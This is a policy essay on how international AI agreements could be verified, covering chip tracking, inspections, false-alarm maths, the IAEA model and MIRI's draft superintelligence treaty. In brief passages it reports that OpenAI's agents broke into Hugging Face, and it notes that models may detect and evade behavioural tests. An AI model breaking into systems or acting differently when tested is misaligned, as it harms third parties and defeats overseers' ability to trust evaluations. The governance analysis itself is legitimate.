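Brazil and Norway have proposed a group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, inspired by the seismologists, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*. For AI, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board has published a brief on verifying claims about how developers train and test frontier systems, which CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises. Trial runs of such verification also need engineers, equipment and a few governments willing to open a data centre.

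### Six ways to check an AI agreement

Suppose several countries agree not to train models above a certain size without permission. Most proposals for checking such an agreement focus on AI chips because chips, unlike algorithms or data, are physical objects that inspectors can count. The table summarises six checks.

| Check | What it observes | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
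| Chip accounting | Who makes, buys and holds AI chips | What the chips are doing; older chips with no recorded owner | Trade records are available now; a full registry needs some engineering |
| Satellite and power data | Big buildings, cooling equipment, heavy electricity use | Small sites; the purpose of the computing | Usable now for large sites |
| On-site inspection | The equipment in a known building | Unknown buildings; activity between visits | Usable now, if the host agrees |
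| Hardware that reports its use | The amount of computing, or the data entering and leaving | Chips without the hardware | Needs research and development |
| Records of training runs | Whether a declared run happened as described | Runs that nobody declared | Needs research and development |
| Protected whistleblowers | Plans, orders and undeclared projects | Projects whose staff stay silent | Usable now where the law protects them |

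Chip accounting is promising because so few companies can make the chips. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, fabricates almost all the most advanced ones, and three firms make the special memory they need. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest.

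A registry could also track where chips are. A chip would answer coded messages from servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay in each reply would show the greatest distance the chip could be from that server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms, reports an estimate that setting up and running the servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

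Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, a classifier found every facility in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and missed all the smaller ones. Smaller data centres use much the same cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets. Data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power around the clock.

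Inspections need no new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates physical visits as highly effective but invasive, and video inspections as moderately effective. That paper's most original proposal is to ask an owner at short notice to send back particular chips, which a company that had resold them could not do.

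The main objection to inspections is that they could expose secrets. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a verification plan for biological weapons partly to protect companies' proprietary information. Inspectors could reduce this problem by visiting only the largest clusters and examining a few randomly chosen racks of chips, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends. Governments could help by keeping AI data centres away from military sites, so that inspectors visiting a data centre do not also see a military site.

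### Devices, records and people

Counting chips does not tell an inspector what they are computing. Engineers have proposed two ways to find out from the hardware, one of which is to build a meter into each chip. H100s already have counters that record their operations, but Nvidia designed these for fixing faults, not for proving to a foreign government what a chip has computed. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

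The other is to attach devices outside the chip, for example on the cables that connect a data centre to the internet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a system that records all traffic on that connection, so that inspectors can later check it against what the operator declared. An external device can be much simpler than an AI chip, and rival governments could build it together or take samples apart to look for hidden functions.

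In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a review from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) prefer external devices for this reason. They think engineers might design, build and deploy some in as little as several months of focused work, but concede that nobody knows how hard or expensive this would be at scale.

Training records would show what a run consisted of. A developer would regularly save copies of the model during training and publish a short code computed from each copy. The code reveals nothing about the model, but it would change if the developer later substituted a different copy. Inspectors could then choose part of the run, repeat it from one saved copy and check whether the result matched the next. To protect the developer's secrets, they would do this in a neutral data centre that both sides helped to build and secure.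 No such data centre exists, and Ansari considers the methods for checking the records immature.

Records and devices cover only declared chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that they cannot rule out research on chips outside the system. People may fill part of this gap, because an engineer can reveal a project that no satellite could recognise. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well and to apply to a wide range of claims. Harack and colleagues are more cautious. They like how quickly governments could set up such programmes, but do not think an agreement should depend on them alone.

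Whistleblowers would need more protection under a treaty than they do under national law. California's frontier AI law protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. But an engineer who reported a secret government project to foreign inspectors might be charged with espionage. A treaty would have to forbid such charges explicitly, and even then few people would want to be the first to rely on that protection.

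The Oxford review finds that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. This conclusion rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and heavy use of AI by armies and intelligence agencies. The review finds much less hope for verifying rules on AI in weapons, because governments are very unlikely to let a rival examine the equipment. Ansari agrees that the checks a treaty most needs are the least mature, and adds that chip manufacturing may become less concentrated before those checks are ready.

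### Why one alarm is not enough

The seismologists' dispute over inspections was really about false alarms, and an AI agreement would have the same problem. Suppose it covers 1,000 data centres, one of which is breaking the rules. A monitoring system raises an alarm at 90 percent of violators and, by mistake, at 5 percent of law-abiding sites. On average it will produce:

- 1 × 0.90 = 0.9 real alarms;
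- 999 × 0.05 ≈ 50 false ones.

Only 0.9 of about 51 alarms are real, so a government that made an accusation after every alarm would be wrong more than 98 percent of the time. This would happen even with a system that sounds accurate, because innocent sites are so much more common than guilty ones.

A second check on the flagged sites helps a great deal. The table assumes that each further check has the same error rates as the first and that its errors are independent of those in earlier checks.

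| Checks a site must fail | Sites still under suspicion | Share that are real violators | Chance of catching the violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1.8% | 90% |
| Two | 3.3 | 24% | 81% |
| Three | 0.9 | 85% | 73% |

Each check also gives the violator another chance to pass, so the numbers in the last column fall. Negotiators would have to choose between missing more violators and accusing more innocent countries.

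The second check must also use different evidence from the first. A cryptocurrency mine could set off both a satellite alarm and a power alarm, because the same electricity use causes both, so combining them would remove few false alarms. Inspections would remove many more, since inspectors could see what kind of chips the building contained. But about 50 innocent sites would have to admit inspectors to catch one violator, and their owners might suspect that the real purpose was spying.

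Another solution would be to improve the first check, but for half the alarms to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.09 percent. Ansari mentions software that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative conditions, which is far short of that standard. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use, so nobody can yet repeat this calculation with real numbers for that method.

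### Where the seismic comparison fails

The shock of an underground explosion crosses borders, as ozone-destroying gases do, but an AI capability may produce no signal that outsiders can detect. They can tell from a data centre's heat and power use that its computers are running, but not whether those computers are answering customers' questions or training a model that can design weapons.

Fujimoto and Benz see this as a basic difference from nuclear arms control. They describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though a treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No equivalent measurement exists that would show every expert whether an AI model is dangerous. Researchers are trying to read models' internal workings, but cannot yet do so well enough to settle an argument between governments. The usual alternative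 is behavioural tests, but these can fail if the model detects that it is being tested.

The comparison also makes AI verification look easier than it is. Seismologists could practise on thousands of earthquakes every year and, because early negotiations failed, on more than 1,500 underground explosions, which showed them what a violation would look like. AI inspectors would have no known violations to study and would have to stage their own.

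Finally, a five-kiloton explosion released the same energy in 1996 as in 1958, while seismologists' instruments kept improving. In AI, by contrast, better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability. If the requirement halved every year, a project that needed 10,000 chips today would need 1,250 in three years, far too few for satellites to find reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the requirement falls. Monitoring known and newly made chips should remain more effective, so it would help to start counting chips early, while the dangerous projects are still large.

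### "Pacing the Frontier"

Many people who build frontier models now want these tools developed. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

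The signatories worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who explained that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals, so the companies want a neutral party to confirm that everyone is slowing down together.

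The request resembles the seismologists' mandate because people who disagree about whether to slow down can all support building the means to slow down. But the letter doesn't specify any particular check, budget or deadline, so a government could satisfy the request with a modest research grant.

According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to US government-led work on the tools. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its model training, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. Outsiders had no way to confirm the pause or see when it ended, and the tools would be meant to check claims like this.

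The political response has been less encouraging. An international effort needs other governments to cooperate, but President Trump has rejected any global scheme to control AI. Amodei's later proposal to place evaluators inside American laboratories would help the US government monitor its own companies, but not China's.

The seismologists started 18 years before the negotiations that used their work. Secure meters inside chips would take an estimated five and a half to eight years, so governments that wait until they want a slowdown will not have the meters in time. Governments could begin with methods that already exist. A first trial, like the seismologists' trial in 1984, might involve a few ordinary commercial data centres in the United States, China and several other countries. Scientists from each country would count the chips, compare the power records with what the operators had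 declared, and publish how often the method raised a false alarm.

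## The International Atomic Energy Agency and proposals for an AI treaty body

The seismologists' network can detect a nuclear test, but governments decide what to do about it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna has more authority. Its inspectors enter nuclear plants, and its board can rule that a country has broken its obligations and report it to the UN Security Council. People who want an AI treaty often use the agency as a model. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) pointed out that governments had managed global dangers before, including nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. The same week, a candidate for UN secretary-general called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

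### From inspectors to the Security Council

The IAEA began work in 1957, and about 180 countries belong to it. A board of 35 governments makes most of its decisions, usually by majority vote, and no country has a veto. The outgoing board fills 13 seats, mostly with countries that have advanced nuclear industries, and the full membership elects the other 22. Member countries fund the agency through compulsory contributions. The agency employs the inspectors, but a country can refuse to admit a particular one.

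The inspectors' right to enter comes from agreements that countries sign. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, known as safeguards. In return they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The treaty does not require safeguards in the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The agency therefore has little experience of checking on the United States and China, which would be the hardest part of an AI treaty.

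Most safeguards work is bookkeeping. A fuel plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 190 should have 510 left. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare it with the plant's records, and leave seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. They are checking whether enough is missing to make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the agency sets that amount at 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities and has over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

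If material is missing or a country blocks an inspection, the director general tells the board. The board can order the country to fix the problem, cut off technical help and report it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Each of the five nuclear powers can veto these Security Council measures. The process can also be slow. An exile group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The board took three years to rule that Iran had broken its agreement, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006.

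### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was an early member of the NPT. In the 1980s, inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year, and each time they could account for the material Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis were working on a secret bomb programme, some of them in other buildings at the same site. Iraq had not declared this work, and in practice inspectors went only where it had declared nuclear material.

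After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to let inspectors go anywhere. That June, a team photographed trucks leaving a military site with huge pieces of calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with powerful magnets, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September, inspectors found documents about the weapons programme and refused to hand them over, so Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days.

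The agency already had the power to request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but first did so in 1993, in North Korea, after other governments shared intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the NPT.

In 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement to the safeguards agreements. A country that accepts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, including mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to a laboratory that can detect uranium particles too small to see. To hide a secret programme, a country would have to remove almost all traces of uranium from its buildings as well as make a false declaration.

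The protocol's main weakness is that it is optional. According to Scher and colleagues, 144 countries allowed these wider visits in June 2025. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. Governments can also ignore what inspectors find. In March 2003 the agency's director general told the Security Council that there was no evidence Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later, and afterwards they found no such programme.

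### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a complete AI treaty of 15 articles, most of them based on arms control agreements. It would ban superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds such a system with current methods.

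The United States and China would lead the coalition, and other countries would join later. The treaty would limit training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. The limits are:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer submits its code and data; American and Chinese inspectors approve the run in writing |
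| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

Countries would have 120 days to register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and move it to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. Large data centres could stay where they were, remain privately owned, and keep running existing models.

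A country can leave things out of its declaration, as Iraq did. Scher and colleagues would try to catch such omissions through sales records, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and each country could face up to 20 such visits a year.

### Who decides, and what happens to violators

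An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would set policy and appoint the head of a technical body. The technical body would track chips, check what they were computing, test models and classify research. It could pause a training run if the model showed worrying abilities. Its head could also tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

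The council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The United States could therefore block an inspection of a suspicious American site, and China could block a ruling that it had broken the treaty. No country has a veto on the IAEA's board, which Scher and colleagues present as the model for the council. They borrowed challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but a violator could protect itself much more easily under the MIRI draft, because the convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its governing council votes to stop it.

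Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' intelligence agencies to make up for this. Each government would run its own verification effort and receive everything the technical body learned. This is realistic, since neither would trust an international agency alone. But the draft promises to protect whistleblowers' identities and also forbids the technical body to withhold information from either government. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret Chinese project could not be sure that the body would keep their name from the Chinese government.

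A country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. The council could then order more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. Any member could also act alone if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. As a last resort, that member could sabotage a data centre by hacking, or destroy it with an air strike. The other members would agree in advance not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards.

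Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 without any such clause, so writing the rules down might restrain attackers as well as encourage them. But if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, the Chinese government would be under enormous pressure to respond, whatever it had signed.

The halt would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could end once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Ending it would also require strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Meeting these conditions could take decades. They are sensible but vague, and because changes to the treaty need consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place by insisting that the conditions had not been met.

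### Sixteen chips for two years

A developer with 16 H100s would not have to register them. How long would such a cluster need to reach the training limit? An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion low-precision operations a second. Scher and colleagues assume that it manages half of that in practice, so:

- 16 chips × 990 trillion ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second;
- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about 731 days.

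The smallest cluster that had to register would be slightly larger and take slightly less than two years. It would reach the lower limit, 10²² FLOP, in about a week. The two limits work together fairly well, because someone with unregistered chips could secretly train a small model but would need about two years or more to train a prohibited one.

Large data centres would allow a much faster breakout. With 100,000 H100s, a country that expelled the inspectors could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and 10²⁶ in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips makes a quick breakout possible. Destroying them would give other countries much longer to respond, perhaps a decade or more, but the world would lose the use of existing AI. Scher and colleagues therefore propose keeping the chips, in the hope that monitoring and the threat of force would deter a breakout.

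### When training gets cheaper

Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on operations, though estimates of the rate differ. Scher and colleagues used an earlier estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. In December 2025, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Their method, which Epoch AI explains on its website, combines models' capabilities with the compute used to train them to separate the effect of better software from the effect of more computing.

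In the December 2026 essay *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), also concluded that algorithms were responsible for most recent progress. He disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which was less than outsiders had typically estimated. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. A reply pointed out that Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may have used more.

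Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ operations to train today. The table shows how long an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would take to train an equally capable model in later years.

| Years from now | If needs fall threefold a year | If needs fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 years | 200 years |
| 1 | 67 years | 33 years |
| 2 | 22 years | 5.6 years |
| 3 | 7.4 years | 11 months |
| 4 | 2.5 years | 8 weeks |
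| 5 | 10 months | 9 days |

At the faster rate, a model like this would fall below the 10²⁴ limit in about two years and seven months. These are projections from past averages, and techniques that help a huge training run may help a small one less. But even if the real trend is much slower, a fixed limit would fail well before a decades-long halt ended.

The limit has probably eroded already. Scher and colleagues set it slightly below the compute that some models near the frontier, such as DeepSeek-V3, had required by August 2025. By December 2026, sixfold annual gains would have reduced compute needs by a factor of about 11, so a legal run could match one that took about 10²⁵ operations when they chose the limit. They would need to cut the limit to about 9 × 10²² operations to give the same protection, and 16 H100s could reach that in 67 days. To restore the two-year delay, they would also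 have to require any cluster larger than one and a half H100s to be registered.

### Revising the limits and restricting research

Scher and colleagues expected this problem, and their first answer is to revise the limits. The technical body would test models from permitted runs to see how capable a model a given amount of computing could produce, and propose lower limits when necessary. If the computing needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, the limits would have to be halved about every five months. Either council member could refuse a reduction. The registration rule would also soon cover ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues do not want governments to monitor and doubt that governments could.

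Their second answer is to slow algorithmic progress, and the first answer depends on it. Countries would ban or supervise research into much more efficient training, better AI chips, and ways to spread training across many small sites, but would allow work on specific applications such as drug discovery. Training runs that needed approval could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research.

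To enforce the restrictions on research, the United States and China would interview researchers and supply auditors to work inside some organisations. The technical body would coordinate the interviews and could arrange to track where researchers worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to track, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions know the basics. As precedents, they cite American laws that make some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it, and a centre that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. They also mention Asilomar, but the biologists there had postponed only a few experiments, while AI researchers might have to give up their specialty for decades.

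AI systems can do research too. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was reasonable to let people keep running existing models, because it was not obvious that these could speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. A treaty signed in 2027 would have to provide for monitoring what people ask existing models to do, as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues had warned that waiting would make this more intrusive control necessary.

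Another approach is to limit a measure of the model itself. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A loss limit would not become outdated merely because training got cheaper. But as Kaplan explains, loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore build a more dangerous model without reaching the limit. An inspector would also need access to the model to measure its loss, which would be impossible if the project were secret.

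### One developer, or several under audit

The MIRI draft would ban everyone from building the most powerful models during the halt. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023 that only one institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), be allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at nearly all mental tasks.) MAGIC's member countries would ban everyone else from developing advanced AI and share the benefits. A later version by Miotti would reserve training above 10²⁴ operations for MAGIC.

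A monopoly would remove the pressure to release a model before a competitor does, and inspectors could focus on one very secure site. A monopoly would also concentrate power. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* weighs the extra time for safety work against the risks of abuse and less innovation, and tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives. MAGIC also assumes that careful scientists with enough time could make advanced AI safe. If they failed, there would be no competing design to fall back on. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, has since called for prohibition.

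*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would let several developers continue building AI under supervision. Above a set compute threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The existing network has no such power, and China is not a member.

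This is the most practical of the three designs because much of it could start soon and become stricter later. But it depends on tests that, according to Britain's institute, cannot certify that a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues also note that a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon, so a worrying score might not persuade anyone to stop. Regulators might rarely succeed if they had to prove that a model was dangerous, but requiring developers to prove that it was safe, as the Venice statement proposed, could make the treaty amount to a ban.

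There is also no agreed compute threshold. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Most are lower than the thresholds in national rules, such as the EU's 10²⁵. Some researchers want to revise thresholds every couple of months, much more often than diplomats usually meet.

### Would the United States and China agree?

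Governments have considered giving up control of a powerful technology before. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have taken over all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports one common explanation, that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came later, when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

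The MIRI draft has the opposite problem. Scher and colleagues admit that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's September 2026 declaration, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as an example of an American belief that a race is under way, but argue that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. They think a race could end in defeat, war or loss of control, so even a government that cares only about its own power has reason to avoid one.

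MIRI replies that political will can appear suddenly, after a crisis or a near miss, and proposes preparing in stages. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for attacks such as hacking critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips within their own borders. Later they would open secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would then negotiate limits on training while jointly testing ways to verify them. The early stages would be worthwhile even if the governments never reached the last one. But the Hugging Face break-in was the kind of warning MIRI had in mind, and five months later neither government had proposed a halt.

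### Abuse of power and lost benefits

A body that tracks chips, supervises research and interviews scientists could help an authoritarian government control them. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider the alternative worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. They suggest narrow powers, openness and control by several countries as safeguards. But their draft would let the United States and China amend the treaty for every other member without a vote and keep everyone else off the council. Adding members with real votes would make abuse harder but would slow decisions by consensus.

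The halt would also deprive people of the benefits better AI could have brought, including medical discoveries. Exemptions for specialised systems would preserve some of these benefits, and existing models would remain available. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the loss. This is convincing for anyone who accepts the 10 percent. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most put it lower. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand, or that a halt would barely reduce it, could reasonably decide that the benefits of better AI matter more.

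### Countries outside the treaty

If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. They therefore want to deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out. MIRI has replied to critics that a coalition could be effective without every country, provided it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them, and access to cloud computing.

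That is plausible while only a few companies can make the chips, but less so if small clusters become sufficient. The evidence from the NPT is mixed. Only a few countries have acquired nuclear weapons since it took effect, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and tested a bomb in 2006 despite the prospect of sanctions. A non-proliferation treaty can succeed despite a few failures, but Scher and colleagues believe that theirs could not survive even one, which is why MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares it instead to a defensive military alliance of former rivals.

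### Is software like uranium?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say AI differs from nuclear technology because it is useful almost everywhere, private companies build it, outsiders have trouble detecting it, and experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be valuable because it gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, cautionary examples such as the failed Baruch Plan, and an easier way to discuss radical proposals.

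This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it is not evidence that an IAEA for AI would work. Hatz also included only works that used the nuclear comparison to make recommendations about AI, and people who considered the comparison useless would have had little reason to write such a work.

The IAEA's approach is best suited to chips, which inspectors can count and seal as they do uranium. A trained model, however, is a file that someone can copy in minutes, so inspectors can't be sure of recovering every copy once it leaves a monitored building. The IAEA has also used the same 25-kilogram threshold for highly enriched uranium since the 1970s, while an AI inspectorate might have to revise its limits several times a year.
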